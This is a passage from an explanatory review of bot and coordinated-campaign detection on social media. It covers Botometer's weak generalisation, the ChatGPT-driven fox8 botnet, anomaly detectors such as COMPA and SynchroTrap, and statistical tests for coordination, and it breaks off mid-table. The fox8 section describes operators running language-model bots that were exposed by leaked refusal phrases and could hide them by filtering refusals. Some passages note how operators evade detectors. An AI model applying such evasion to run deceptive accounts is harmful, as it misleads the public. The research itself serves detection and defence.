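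Echeverría and colleagues designed a test called "Leave One Botnet Out" to measure this weakness directly. A standard test sets aside some accounts from every botnet, so the classifier has already learned from other members of the same family. Their test removes an entire family from the training data and then tests the classifier on that family alone, as if the botnet had just appeared. In the fairest version of the experiment, they drew 500 accounts from each family that was large enough, added an equal number of real users and repeated the procedure 100 times.

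On average, the classifier detected 94% of a family's bots when it had trained on some of them and 58% when it had trained on none. Detection of the Bursty Bots stayed at about 98% without any examples, but detection of one group from the 2017 study fell from 94% to 0.7%. High accuracy on known botnets was therefore a poor predictor of performance on new ones.

The team then returned a few members of the missing family to the training data to see how quickly the classifier could learn:

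| Family | No examples | 8 examples | 32 examples | 256 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts that quote Star Wars novels | 59% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| One group of newer spambots | 1% | 72% | 95% | 98% |
| Older spammers of scam links | 2% | 11% | 49% | 82% |
| Bots caught by honeypots | 80% | 80% | 81% | 84% |

For the newer spambots, eight examples raised the detection rate from almost nothing to 72%. A platform that finds a few accounts from a uniform botnet can often find most of the rest. Detection improved very little for the honeypot collection, probably because its accounts had less in common.

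In *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023) questioned whether the classifiers had learned much about bots. On commonly used benchmark datasets of labelled accounts, they replaced the elaborate classifiers with decision trees of at most four yes/no questions in a row. The trees came within ten percentage points of the best published accuracy on almost every benchmark.

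On the 2017 collection, a single question was enough to classify accounts with 98% accuracy. One such question was whether the account had ever tweeted the word "earthquake". This worked because the genuine accounts came from an earlier project on detecting natural disasters, which had contacted people who tweeted about them. On another benchmark, checking whether Twitter had verified the account was almost enough, because the collection started from well-known users and every verified account was automatically labelled as human.

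To test whether classifiers trained on some collections of accounts would work on others, Hays and colleagues trained them on all the benchmarks except one and tested them on that one. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of bots and the share of people labelled correctly. Guessing would score 50%, and the classifiers scored between 52% and 57% on six of the ten benchmarks. The three best results, between 77% and 84%, were for collections that shared accounts or methods with the others. The classifiers used at most four basic features, such as numbers of followers and tweets, so the test does not show how Botometer would have done with its thousand features. But it suggests that the patterns used to identify bots often reflected how a particular collection was made.

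Botometer's developers needed access to Twitter's data to keep adding new examples. Twitter, renamed X in 2023, ended free access that year. Elmas found that individual users were making about 520 checks a day that June and none by early July. A successor, Botometer X, mainly supplies archived scores based on data from before June 2023, according to OSoMe's *Botometer X Python API*. Indiana University's *Botometer Pro Api* states that users can calculate new scores if they supply the data themselves. *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025), a literature review, concludes that without current data from X, researchers cannot reliably verify how well detectors perform there.

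No single tool seems to have replaced Botometer. Elmas describes newer research on messaging apps and video platforms, on networks of accounts, and on features of an account's history, which are harder to fake than the text of a post. Results for detectors aimed at LLM-driven bots vary widely. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (Xiong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites accuracy above 98% in one controlled test and evasion rates of up to 29.6% in another.

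### The fox8 botnet

In 2023 two of Botometer's developers, Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer, found a botnet that appeared to use ChatGPT. They describe it in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*. ChatGPT refuses certain requests with a stock reply that identifies it as an AI language model. An operator's software that posts whatever the model returns will sometimes post one of these refusals.

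Yang and Menczer searched Twitter for the phrase "as an ai language model" and found 12,226 tweets by 9,112 accounts, posted between October 2022 and April 2023. The phrase alone was a poor signature, because 76 of the 100 accounts they examined probably belonged to people sharing something ChatGPT had written. But some of the likely bots kept linking to the same three websites, including fox8.news. Of the accounts that had posted the phrase, 1,140 also linked to at least one of these sites, and Yang and Menczer named this group the fox8 botnet.

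Technical evidence supported the link. Someone had registered the three domains within two days of each other in February 2023 and hidden the owner's identity. The sites shared a network address and appeared to use the same template. They copied their articles from established publishers and urged visitors to install suspicious software.

The accounts looked fairly ordinary. Most were more than seven years old, and on average they had 74 followers and about 150 tweets. They mixed original posts, replies and retweets, and many posted selfies stolen from other sites. Only about 3% of their tweets linked to the three websites. Most of their hashtags concerned cryptocurrency.

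Botometer gave scores typical of people to nearly all the accounts that Yang and Menczer studied, and with the common threshold of 2.5 out of 5, it detected almost none. Its developers had trained it before ChatGPT existed, but Yang and Menczer point out that even human experts could not easily recognise these accounts as bots by inspecting them one at a time.

They then tried two programs for detecting AI-written text. GPTZero, a commercial service, gave almost every tweet a probability near zero, including the refusals. OpenAI's classifier was more promising. Yang and Menczer averaged its scores over each account's tweets and compared the botnet with 1,140 human accounts whose tweets dated from years before ChatGPT. The bots averaged 57.7 out of 100 and the humans 48.6. The best threshold gave an F1 score of 84 out of 100, but they chose it using the same accounts they tested it on.

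The method failed on ordinary Twitter users. Among 1,986 randomly chosen accounts with suitable tweets, it flagged 815, or 41%. Yang and Menczer examined the 250 with the highest scores and found only a few that looked suspicious. Typical social media posts were too short for the classifier. Many of the other accounts had posted just one or two very short tweets, and even "thank you" and "amen" received scores above 60.

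### When operators stop making slips

The search found only accounts that had posted a refusal by mistake, so the 1,140 known members of fox8 exclude any other accounts the same operator ran that never posted one. Yang and Menczer suspected that fox8 was only "the tip of the iceberg", and they expected future operators to filter out refusals or switch to models that don't refuse.

A filter would have hidden the first clue, but the accounts would still have linked to the same websites and followed one another, with each account following about 13 others in the botnet on average. Any two of them were also about twelve times as likely to be linked by a reply as two accounts in a comparison group of people who had posted the same phrase. An investigator could have started from any of these patterns, but would have needed some reason to examine those 1,140 accounts among the many millions on Twitter.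 The mayoral candidate's network would leave even less evidence, because it has no website to promote and its accounts have no need to follow one another.

Yang and Menczer suggest searching for other refusal phrases and training new detectors on the bots that turn up. This would help against similar botnets, but the training data would contain only bots whose operators were careless. A classifier trained on it could repeat the "earthquake" mistake by learning the habits of operators who get caught.

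### Why defenders still use signatures

Signatures remain useful because a good one produces few false alarms. Genuine users rarely link to an obscure website that a botnet has set up, except perhaps to warn others about it. The refusal phrase was much less reliable because thousands of people had shared ChatGPT replies that contained it. Learned signatures can also have low false positive rates on data similar to their training data. The most accurate classifier that Echeverría and colleagues trained on all their botnets wrongly flagged 344 of 31,505 real users, about 1%.

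A reviewer can also check the reasons for a match. If a platform suspends an account because it shares a device with 200 known fakes, a second employee can check the login records and decide whether the account might belong to someone who used the same library computer. A Botometer score is harder to review because it combines more than a thousand features. Version 4 made review slightly easier by reporting which type of bot an account most resembled.

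Companies can share signatures more easily than baselines, because a list of domains means the same thing on every platform, while a model of normal behaviour on Instagram may be little use on Telegram. Meta publishes indicators from the influence operations it removes in a public GitHub repository, so that other companies and researchers can search for them. Information from OpenAI led Meta to a Russian network built around a fictitious think tank, the "International Burke Institute". Meta removed 24 accounts and Pages and published indicators for the operation, which was also on Telegram, TikTok, YouTube and X.

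Published indicators can go out of date quickly, since operators can read them and register new domains. Doppelganger constantly replaces its fake websites. But replacing everything takes work, and commercial operators have a reason to reuse what they have. The for-hire network that Meta removed in 2026 probably served several clients with the same tactics. If the firm behind the mayoral candidate's accounts used the same devices for its next client, evidence from the first campaign could expose the second. The first campaign would still have to be found without a signature.

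## Anomalies in a single account

An anomaly detector that examines one account at a time can compare it with a population baseline, which describes how other people behave, or a self baseline, which describes how the same account has behaved in the past. Suppose a retired teacher who has written a few posts a week in Portuguese suddenly starts promoting cryptocurrency in English. This may look normal against a population baseline, because plenty of people do it, but it would be a sharp break from the self baseline. An account that has liked 300 pages a day since it opened would stand out only against a population baseline, because hardly anyone else does this but the account's own behavior has never changed.

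### Comparing an account with other people

In *Towards Detecting Anomalous User Behavior in Online Social Networks* (2014), Viswanath, Bashir and colleagues built a population baseline from Facebook likes to find accounts that sell them. An account can like a page only once, so a service that sells 10,000 likes for one page needs 10,000 accounts. To recover the cost, it uses each account for many customers. The team expected this reuse to affect when the accounts liked pages or which pages they liked, whatever methods the service used.

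They counted how many pages each of 11,851 randomly chosen users liked per day over six months, which gave a row of 181 numbers per user. They then applied principal component analysis, a statistical technique that finds a few patterns from which most of the rows can be roughly rebuilt. One pattern might be a difference between weekdays and weekends. The technique first finds the pattern that accounts for the most variation, then the one that accounts for the most of what remains, and so on. The team kept five patterns because further ones added little.

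To score a user, the detector combines the five patterns in whatever proportions come closest to that user's row. The anomaly score measures the leftover variation that they cannot reproduce:

score = ‖x − PPᵀx‖²

Here x is the user's row, P contains the five patterns, and PPᵀx is the closest combination of them. The score is the sum of the squared differences between x and PPᵀx.

In a simplified version, each user has two numbers, likes on weekdays and likes at weekends, and the only pattern is three weekday likes for every four weekend likes. A user with 30 and 40 likes fits the pattern exactly and scores 0. For a user with 10 and 5 likes, the closest fit is 6 and 8. The differences are 4 and −3, and their squares add up to a score of 25. The lighter user is therefore more anomalous, although a limit on the number of likes would flag the heavier user first.

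The team also applied the method to the number of likes in each of 224 page categories and to how varied the categories were from day to day. They set the threshold to flag 3% of the random users because Facebook estimated that roughly this share of accounts were spam, duplicates or otherwise undesirable.

For the test, they bought likes from black-market services and recorded which accounts delivered them. They added members of collusion networks, where people earn credits by liking one another's pages, and accounts that malware in the owner's browser appeared to control. Combining all three kinds of data, the detector flagged 66% of these accounts. At the same false positive rate, a limit on likes per day would have caught 26%. The result varied greatly by type:

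| Type of account | Accounts tested | Accounts flagged | Share of the type's likes that came from flagged accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-market | 3,254 | 91% | 98% |
| Collusion network | 902 | 29% | 91% |
| Compromised by malware | 1,040 | 16% | 64% |

The overall figure is high mainly because most of the test accounts came from the black market. With equal numbers of each account type, the detection rate would have been below half. Collusion and malware accounts mix paid or forced likes with a real person's own likes, and the detector usually missed the accounts with few likes in total.

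Viswanath and colleagues report a false positive rate of 0.3%, which depends on a generous assumption. Their detector flagged up to 3.3% of 1,274 presumably genuine users, and the team subtracted 3 percentage points for the undesirable accounts Facebook expected among its users. But these users were the team's own Facebook friends and members of two groups for computer scientists, chosen because they were less likely to be fake or infected, so the true rate is probably between 0.3% and 3.3%.

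The method found suspicious accounts that nobody had labelled. The team paid for ten ordinary advertising campaigns on Facebook and tested 2,767 of the users who liked the advertised pages. The detector flagged 1,867 of them, or 67%. Facebook's systems later removed about half of the likes from the more recent campaigns.

The training data came from random users and so contained some fakes, but the baseline still worked because they were few. The team estimated that an operator would have needed more than 30 million accounts to corrupt it with an equal share of fakes. Operators could also avoid detection by doing less. In a simulation, the median account had to cut its likes to about a third before the detector stopped flagging it. That would hurt a business that sells likes by the thousand, but the mayoral candidate's accounts have little to cut because they comment only a few times during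 a campaign.

### Training on genuine accounts only

A two-class classifier such as Botometer learns a boundary between bots and people. A one-class classifier, trained only on accounts known to be genuine, learns a boundary around those accounts and flags whatever falls outside it. Rodríguez-Ruiz, Mata-Sánchez and colleagues (2020), in *A one-class classification approach for bot detection on Twitter*, tested this method on several types of bot and reported an AUC above 0.89.

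The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen bot gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen genuine account. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1. An AUC of 0.89 means the bot gets the higher score in 89% of such pairs. It does not measure how many genuine users a platform would flag at a threshold low enough to catch most bots.

*Anomaly Detection as a Method for Uncovering Twitter Bots*, a thesis, compares one-class and two-class classifiers. One-class classifiers did better, and more consistently, on types of bot that were missing from the training data, while two-class classifiers did better on types they had trained on. The thesis suggests using one-class classifiers as an early-warning system for new bots, possibly combined with a two-class classifier for familiar ones.

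This advantage matters because two-class classifiers still struggle with unfamiliar bots, as one did when Echeverría and colleagues tested it in 2018. Hays and colleagues concluded that adding many more datasets would not help much if researchers kept collecting and labelling bots in the same simple ways. *Generalizable Social Bot Detection via Multi-Granularity Summarization and Domain-Invariant Learning* (2026) still describes poor performance on unseen datasets as a common limitation. Its method trains a two-class classifier to rely less on patterns peculiar to one dataset, which improved results on others.

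However, one-class training does not solve the problem of unrepresentative data. If the genuine accounts all belonged to people who had tweeted about earthquakes, as in one benchmark that Hays and colleagues examined, the classifier could treat everyone else as an anomaly.

### Comparing an account with its own past

A self baseline is most useful when an account changes hands. *Towards Detecting Compromised Accounts on Social Networks* (Egele, Stringhini and colleagues, 2015) describes COMPA, a system for detecting hijacked accounts. COMPA uses an account's earlier messages to learn the owner's usual hours, apps, languages, topics, linked websites and contacts. It then scores each feature of a new message against these habits, from 0 (perfectly normal) to 1 (highly anomalous), and combines the scores.

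In April 2013, hijackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report falsely that an explosion at the White House had injured President Obama. The S&P 500 share index briefly lost 1%, or $136 billion. The attack consisted of one message without a link, so a detector that looked for malicious websites or repeated posts would have missed it. Egele and colleagues found that COMPA would have flagged the message, along with those from three other hijacked news and company accounts. It would not have flagged the messages from a hack that the restaurant chain Chipotle staged on its own account for publicity, because they fitted the account's habits.

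News organisations and companies post fairly consistently, but ordinary people try new apps and features, so COMPA would raise more false alarms about them. To limit false alarms, it first grouped similar messages from different accounts, then flagged the accounts only if many of the messages broke their senders' habits.

An account can also change identity without being hijacked. An operator may build an audience with a popular persona, then use the account for something else or sell it. One Turkish account posed as an attractive woman, posted romantic quotations and gained 40,000 followers. It was sold on an underground forum, and the new owner deleted the old tweets and turned it into an anonymous political account that attacked an election-monitoring group. Elmas, Overdorf and Aberer (2020), in *Misleading Repurposing on Twitter*, flagged about 106,000 accounts that may have been repurposed.

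The deleted tweets would have prevented outsiders from comparing the account with its past. Elmas and colleagues instead used the Internet Archive's collection of 1% of all tweets, which also preserved each user's name and profile description at the time of the tweet. They still had to separate deception from legitimate changes, such as a new surname or the transfer of the @POTUS account to the next US president. A platform can keep its own full history. Facebook records old names and tells the followers of popular accounts about changes, though few platforms had such measures when the team wrote.

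### How much change is normal

Isuru Ariyarathne and colleagues asked whether the amount of change in an account's behaviour could expose manipulation other than hijacking. In *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation*, they encode an account's activity as a string of symbols, with T for a post, r for a retweet, p for a reply and a dot for a long pause. A second string records whether each post contained text, links, hashtags, pictures or mentions. They cut the strings into segments and compare later segments with earlier ones.

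One way to compare two segments is to compress them, as a computer does when it makes a file smaller:

distance = (C(s₁s₂) − min{C(s₁), C(s₂)}) / max{C(s₁), C(s₂)}

C is the compressed length. Suppose each segment compresses to 20 bytes by itself. If the two compress to 23 bytes together, they share most of their patterns, and the distance is (23 − 20)/20 = 0.15. If they compress to 38 bytes together, they have little in common, and the distance is 0.9.

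The team summarised each account's distances in 20 numbers. On a related measure of distance, genuine accounts mostly scored between 0.1 and 0.3, which means they changed a little over time. Some groups of bots hardly changed, and others changed a great deal. The method therefore combines the self baseline with a population baseline to test whether an account changes as much as people usually do.

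The team made the final decision with a classifier that gives an account the label most common among similar labelled accounts. This makes the complete detector signature-based, even though it measures departures from an account's past. On 32,056 bots and 42,773 genuine accounts, it achieved an F1 score of 86 out of 100, compared with 92 for Botometer version 4. Both were trained and tested on accounts from the same collections, so neither score is good evidence of how well they would detect new botnets. Nearly half of the genuine accounts came from a collection of celebrity accounts, whose habits may differ from those of ordinary users.

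The detector did better on accounts from 32 influence campaigns, with an average F1 score of 88. The best of three rival methods, which looked for accounts that were active at the same times, scored 76. But Ariyarathne and colleagues held out only one account at a time for testing, so the classifier was trained on the rest of that account's campaign. The test therefore measures how well a platform could find the remaining members of a campaign it had partly uncovered.

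The team also tested the fox8 botnet, whose operator used ChatGPT. Its accounts varied their mix of posts, replies and retweets about as much as people did, but more often changed the kinds of content they posted. The detector's F1 score was 94, while two methods that compared accounts with one another scored 99.

A self baseline is much less informative about an account that was fake from the start, because the operator also produced the past behaviour used as the baseline. One of the mayoral candidate's accounts might post about football for months and then turn to parking. COMPA could notice the new topic, but a genuine resident would also start writing about parking when the council announced a housing scheme. The two topics would look identical in the strings of symbols, because both consist of posts with text.

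### Unusual people and accounts with no behaviour

Some genuine users are unusual by one baseline and ordinary by the other. A football fan who likes hundreds of pages stands out from the population but has probably always done so. The method of Viswanath and colleagues tolerates some of this variation, since genuine users could have 50 to 100 more likes than compromised accounts before the detector became equally likely to flag them. This tolerance is limited because the leftover variation grows with activity. In the simplified example, a user with 100 and 50 likes instead of 10 and 5 would score 2,500 instead of 25.

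A population baseline gives little reason to suspect a nurse who starts working night shifts and posts at three in the morning, because plenty of people post at that hour. COMPA, however, compares each account with its own history, so it would treat the nurse's first night-time posts as anomalies, much as if someone in another time zone had taken over the account. If the nurse had alternated between day and night shifts for months, the account's baseline would already include posts from both.

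Both baselines can mislead a platform about a volunteer who uses a scheduling tool to post for a charity. When the volunteer starts using the tool, the posts come from a new app and probably at different hours, so COMPA may suspect a hijacking. Later the account may post so regularly that it resembles a bot. Software publishes the posts, but the volunteer has not deceived anyone about who is behind them. More timing data would not settle the matter, because the platform needs to know whether the charity is real and whether the volunteer works for it.

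Dormant fakes are even harder to detect, because they have no activity to compare. Viswanath and colleagues left out users with no likes in the period they examined, and Ariyarathne and colleagues required at least 20 tweets. COMPA needs at least 10 messages from an account. Egele and colleagues argued that accounts with fewer posed little threat, since they were either new or very inactive.

A script created the 575,000 dormant accounts in bursts, and Meta believes that the operator was storing them so that they would look older and more legitimate when used. Their implausible Hindi names were one clue, and registration details that differed from those of genuine users were another.

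Checking such details is still anomaly detection with a population baseline, but the baseline describes how people sign up instead of what they do afterwards. Meta does not name the registration details or report how many genuine accounts checking them would flag, so outsiders cannot tell how well the method would work elsewhere. The names were an unusually crude mistake, and a rule loose enough to catch subtler mistakes might also flag people whose names are rare or come from another language. A burst of registrations may stay useful as a clue for longer, but the platform can see it only by looking at many accounts together.

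## Anomalies in a group: similarity too great for chance

Group-level anomaly detectors look for similarities between accounts that are too great to be chance. If 500 accounts register in the same minute and all go on to follow the same people, coincidence is an unlikely explanation. Since no account has to look odd by itself, these detectors are a natural choice against the mayoral candidate's network, where every account passes for human.

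### From shared traces to clusters

Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, developed a general method for finding such groups. It assumes that genuine users act more or less independently, so a surprising lack of independence is evidence of coordination. An analyst who uses the method takes five steps:

1. Choose a trace that coordinated accounts would probably share, such as links, hashtags, images or posting times, and leave out accounts with too little activity to judge.
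2. Connect each account to the traces it has left.
3. Compute how similar each pair of accounts is.
4. Keep only the most improbable similarities, for example the top 0.5%, and treat each as a tie between two accounts.
5. Extract the clusters, which are the groups of accounts that these ties join together.

The third step usually gives rare traces more weight than popular ones. Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior integrating evidence*, use the weight ln(1 + N/n), where N is the number of accounts and n is the number that used the trace. The similarity of two accounts is then

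similarity = Σ aⱼbⱼ / (√Σaⱼ² × √Σbⱼ²)

where aⱼ is the number of times one account used trace j, multiplied by the weight of that trace, and bⱼ is the same for the other account. The result runs from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (the same traces in the same proportions).

Among 10,000 accounts, a news story that 5,000 of them shared has a weight of 1.1, and an obscure page that ten of them shared has a weight of 6.9. Suppose two accounts have each shared one such story and one such page. Their similarity is 0.02 if they have only the story in common and 0.98 if they have only the page in common.

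Pacheco and colleagues tried the method on five sets of Twitter data:

| Trace | Subject | What ties two accounts together | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account names | Accounts checked with Botometer | Using the same name at different times | 7,879 accounts, including six that swapped pro-Trump and anti-Trump names |
| Images | Protests in Hong Kong | Overlap in the top 1% | 315 accounts in three clusters, one for the protests and two against |
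| Hashtags | US midterm elections of 2018 | The same sequence of five or more hashtags on the same day | 1,809 accounts |
| Retweets | The White Helmets, a volunteer organisation in Syria | Overlap in the top 0.5% | A cluster for the organisation and a cluster against it |
| Posting times | Cryptocurrencies | Overlap in the top 0.5%, by 30-minute periods | Clusters promoting particular coins, and unrelated spam |

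The team chose hashtags because they reasoned that an operator could have a language model paraphrase every post, but the posts would still need the same hashtags to reach the same audience. The mayoral candidate's accounts don't need shared hashtags, because they reach their audience by posting under the local paper's articles.

A rule that keeps the top 0.5% of similarities always keeps something, even if nobody has coordinated. Pacheco and colleagues therefore recommended inspecting the clusters by hand and suggested that later work test each tie against chance. Combining timing with another trace also helps. *A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021) quotes the usual reasoning that many people share the same links, but independent people are unlikely to do so repeatedly and at nearly the same moment.

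### SynchroTrap at Facebook and Instagram

Facebook was already using this reasoning on a much larger scale. *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) describes SynchroTrap, which looks for accounts that repeatedly act together over a period such as a week. Two actions match if they happen within a set time of each other, such as an hour, and either have the same target (such as a Facebook page that both accounts like) or come from the same network address.

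SynchroTrap measures the similarity of two accounts by dividing the number of matched actions by the number of distinct actions they took between them. If each account follows 50 people on Instagram and 40 of those actions match, the similarity is 40 / (50 + 50 − 40), or 67%. The system links pairs whose similarity exceeds a threshold, extracts the clusters and discards those with fewer than 200 accounts, because Facebook's security team had found that almost every account in the larger clusters was malicious.

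Facebook had more than 600 million daily users at the time, who form about 180 quadrillion pairs. SynchroTrap avoided most of these comparisons by looking only at accounts that shared a target or an address. In August 2013 it found 1,156 campaigns with more than two million accounts:

| Activity | Campaigns | Accounts | Precision | Share that Facebook's other detectors had missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
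| Liking pages | 201 | 730,000 | 99.0% | 76% |
| Following on Instagram | 531 | 589,000 | 99.7% | 89% |
| Logging in | 321 | 564,000 | 100% | 98% |
| Installing apps | 74 | 164,000 | 100% | – |
| Uploading photos | 29 | 120,000 | 100% | – |

Facebook's security staff estimated the precision by inspecting random samples. They counted a detection as correct if the account was malicious, whether fake or hijacked. Of the accounts they classified in the app campaigns, only 29% were fake, while attackers had hijacked 64% through malware or by deceiving the owners. The detection rate is unknown, as it usually is outside an experiment.

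Cao and colleagues think SynchroTrap worked because attackers had deadlines and few machines. A customer who buys 10,000 likes wants them this week, so the seller's accounts have to like the same page at about the same time. An operator could spread the actions out but would then deliver more slowly. The team proved an upper limit on how many accounts can act on one target without being similar enough for SynchroTrap to flag. With the paper's example settings, a week divided into hours, the proven limit is about 10⁴⁹ accounts, which gives no practical protection, though the real limit may be far lower.

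The candidate's operator also has a deadline, election day, but forty comments spread over a day would produce few matches within an hour. The accounts posting them would also fall short of the 200 that SynchroTrap requires, unless the same tactics linked them to the rest of the network.

### Shared devices and addresses

SynchroTrap's login data are more promising against the candidate's network, because they don't depend on what the accounts post. In one case, 450 accounts uploaded spam photos for diet pills over a week, and the whole group moved between a few network addresses. Uploads from 450 ordinary accounts came from many addresses at scattered times. Cao and colleagues suggest that a platform could also compare security cookies, small files that identify a particular browser, to identify the device more closely than a network address does. Only the platform can see these data.

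The significance of a shared IP address depends on how many users normally share it. Most addresses used to reach Facebook had fewer than 100 users a day, but a few had more than 100,000, and some addresses in the detected campaigns belonged to proxies or public access points. A single shared address is therefore weak evidence. Coincidence is much less likely if two accounts keep logging in within minutes of each other, all week and from the same sequence of addresses.

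Once SynchroTrap had found a cluster, Facebook could turn the cluster's addresses, cookies and promoted pages into signatures that blocked later attacks almost immediately. SynchroTrap itself was too slow to do this because it took hours to process each day's data.

### How many pairs match by chance

Suppose a platform examines 10,000 accounts, which form about 50 million pairs. Each account has shared 20 of the 1,000 links in circulation, and two of the accounts have 8 links in common. If everyone chooses links independently and every link is equally popular, the probability that two accounts have exactly m links in common is

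P(m) = C(20, m) × C(980, 20 − m) / C(1000, 20)

where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r things from n. On average, two accounts would have 0.4 links in common. The probability of 8 or more is about 6 in 10 billion. Among 50 million pairs, the platform should expect about 0.03 such pairs by chance, so it has good reason to investigate the one it found.

Now suppose the 10,000 accounts belong to supporters of the same party, who all read the same few websites and choose from the same 100 links. Two accounts would then have 4 links in common on average. The probability of 8 or more rises to about 2%, and the platform should expect about 900,000 such pairs. An overlap of 8 links is therefore no reason for suspicion here, even though the two accounts have done the same thing as in the previous case.

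The platform could raise the threshold. With 100 links, it would have to require 15 shared links instead of 8 to bring the expected number of false pairs back down to about 0.04, and a pair of fakes that shared 8 links would then go undetected. The calculation is simple once the baseline is known, but a real platform has to estimate from the data which links people would have chosen anyway, and some of that data may come from the fakes.

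### Fans, activists and breaking news

The party supporters are real people coordinating organically. Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior*, point out that people often converge on the same behaviour without planning to, through viral trends, memes and hashtags. Other people coordinate deliberately and openly. Di Marco and colleagues describe the accounts they study in data on the 2019 UK general election as coordinated, but do not call them inauthentic because the data cannot establish who was behind them.

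Football fans could easily set off a detector based on retweets. If 300 supporters turn on notifications for their club, they may retweet every announcement within minutes, much as the Rome candidate's bots did with the candidate's tweets. A baseline that allows for the club's popularity would account for some of the overlap, but it would not separate fans from bots that promote an equally popular account. The platform would need other evidence, such as shared devices.

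Breaking news causes similar behaviour among people who have even less in common. Thousands may post the same headline within a minute of an earthquake, and the share buttons on news websites give them identical text. The baseline has to allow for how quickly everyone reacts to the story. Sharing one headline is weak evidence of coordination, but it is harder to explain why the same accounts would react together to fifty unrelated stories.

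A better baseline may not help with activists. The largest cluster that Pacheco and colleagues found in a day of hashtag data consisted of 404 accounts that had posted through Backfire Trump, an app that tweeted at President Trump whenever gun violence killed someone. The accounts were coordinated and software wrote their posts, so the detector was right to flag them. Whether they deceived anyone depends on whether real people had chosen to use the app under their own identities. Bot scores would be a poor guide to this, because in two of the three datasets where the team could check, most of the coordinated accounts had scores typical of humans. Schroeder and colleagues expect the same difficulty with AI swarms, since genuine grassroots activity also tends to come in bursts.

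### Politicians, academics and state campaigns

*On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis* (Vargas, Emami and Traynor, 2020) tested whether patterns of coordination could separate state campaigns from ordinary communities. It compared ten campaigns that Twitter disclosed with members of the US Congress, members of the UK Parliament, academic and professional security researchers, and a set of random users.

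For each group, they built six networks per day or week. One recorded who retweeted whom within the group. The other five connected accounts that, within a minute of each other, posted the same text, link or hashtag, mentioned the same user, or retweeted the same accounts. They then trained a classifier on 42 statistics, such as the number of connections and the size of the largest cluster. The classifier learned from known campaigns, so it was a signature detector for groups, even though it used the same kind of network as an anomaly detector.

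The classifier recognised new activity by campaigns it had trained on with an F1 score of 98 out of 100. On campaigns and communities it had not trained on, its best F1 score was 71. It still detected 88% of the campaigns' activity, but its precision was only 60%. Precision fell to 28% in a version of the test with fewer campaigns to train on and to detect.

Part of the problem was that campaigns changed their habits. Accounts in one Saudi campaign posted identical tweets for most of 2018, then stopped and coordinated mainly through links and hashtags. A Turkish campaign used a steady mix throughout. Training the classifier on one campaign was therefore often little use against another.

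Ordinary communities changed too. Vargas and colleagues examined the ten days on which the classifier most often mistook a community for a campaign. On two of those days, members of Congress were reacting to the 2019 State of the Union address and to a declaration of national emergency. On a third, British members of Parliament were marking Remembrance Sunday. The team found no event behind the other seven, which had fairly little coordinated activity. They concluded that platforms should treat coordination as a matter of degree, because a yes-or-no classification would lead platforms to suspend legitimate users.

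Schoch, Keller and colleagues (2022), in *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world*, objected to these comparison groups because politicians often have staff who post for them, and a campaign that poses as ordinary citizens doesn't try to resemble Congress. For several campaigns, the study instead sampled ordinary users from the targeted country who tweeted about as often as the campaign's accounts. A second sample consisted of people who had also used the campaign's hashtags.

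Their detector flags an account that posts the same text as another within a minute, or that retweets the same posts as another within a minute at least ten times. Across 33 campaigns with at least 50,000 tweets each, it flagged 74% of a campaign's accounts on average. The campaigns came from many countries but left similar traces, which the team attributes to paid staff saving effort by reusing text. In the Internet Research Agency's US campaign, the detector flagged more than 80% of the accounts and about 1% of the comparison users.

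The team also tried the rule on #allesindenArm, a German campaign in which people posted personal messages to encourage COVID-19 vaccination. Its participants coordinated openly to some extent, but the rule flagged them about as rarely as it flagged random users. This is encouraging, although people who write personal messages are easier to tell apart from fake accounts than people who all post through the same app.

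The 1% may be too low for close communities. A random sample of people who use a hashtag will rarely include a whole circle of friends who copy one another, so it leaves out much of the organic coordination that could cause false alarms. The 74% may be too high, because Twitter could have found the campaigns by looking for similar patterns. Schoch and colleagues partly addressed this concern with a campaign run by South Korea's secret service. Its account names came from its agents' laptops, not from Twitter.

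The traces may also be less universal than the study suggests. *Inductive detection of influence operations via graph learning* compared how quickly accounts shared the same links. Chinese and Iranian campaigns from 2019 showed little or no coordination over short periods compared with the baseline, while later campaigns from both countries showed much more. A detector based only on shared links would have made the accounts in the earlier campaigns seem independent.

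### Better baselines and several traces

Without a suitable baseline, researchers may also see coordination where there is none. *Evidence of inter-state coordination amongst state-backed information operations* reported that accounts working for different governments appeared to collaborate. According to *Statistical Detectability of Coordination* (Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä, 2026), a 2025 study by Pantè and colleagues added ordinary accounts for comparison and found no statistical evidence for earlier claims of this kind.

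Silva and colleagues built a baseline that keeps each account's level of activity and each item's popularity but shuffles who shared what. They ran 100,000 simulations for each combination of activity levels. The p-value is the share of simulations in which the similarity is at least as high as the observed similarity, and a small p-value means chance is a poor explanation.

The same similarity can be anomalous for one pair of accounts and normal for another when compared with the baseline. In data on a Cuban campaign, two pairs of accounts each had a hashtag similarity of about 0.74. Fewer than 1% of the simulations produced a similarity that high for the less active pair, but over 90% did for the more active pair, because accounts that use hundreds of hashtags will nearly all use the popular ones.

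The team then combined evidence from retweets, hashtags and links by multiplying the p-values, so that several weak similarities could add up. Over nine state campaigns, the best version had an average AUC of about 0.75. It was almost perfect on a Venezuelan campaign, but scored 0.34 on an Iranian one, worse than random guessing. These figures leave out about half of the campaign accounts, because each account needed at least ten posts with the relevant trace. An account that commented six times on the mayoral race would not qualify.

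Their baseline does not allow for shared interests. In the example with 10,000 party supporters, the baseline would predict more overlap because the same 100 links were popular with everyone. But if only 500 of the accounts belonged to party supporters and the rest shared other things, the 500 would still look coordinated.

Iannucci and colleagues measured how much the choice of baseline matters. They took 26 state campaigns and seven kinds of trace, and checked whether accounts that acted on the same item did so closer together in time than a baseline predicted. From the strength of this signal and the number of accounts, they calculated whether a fast test should be able to detect the campaign:

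| What the baseline allows for | Share of 199 networks in which detection should be easy |
|---|---|
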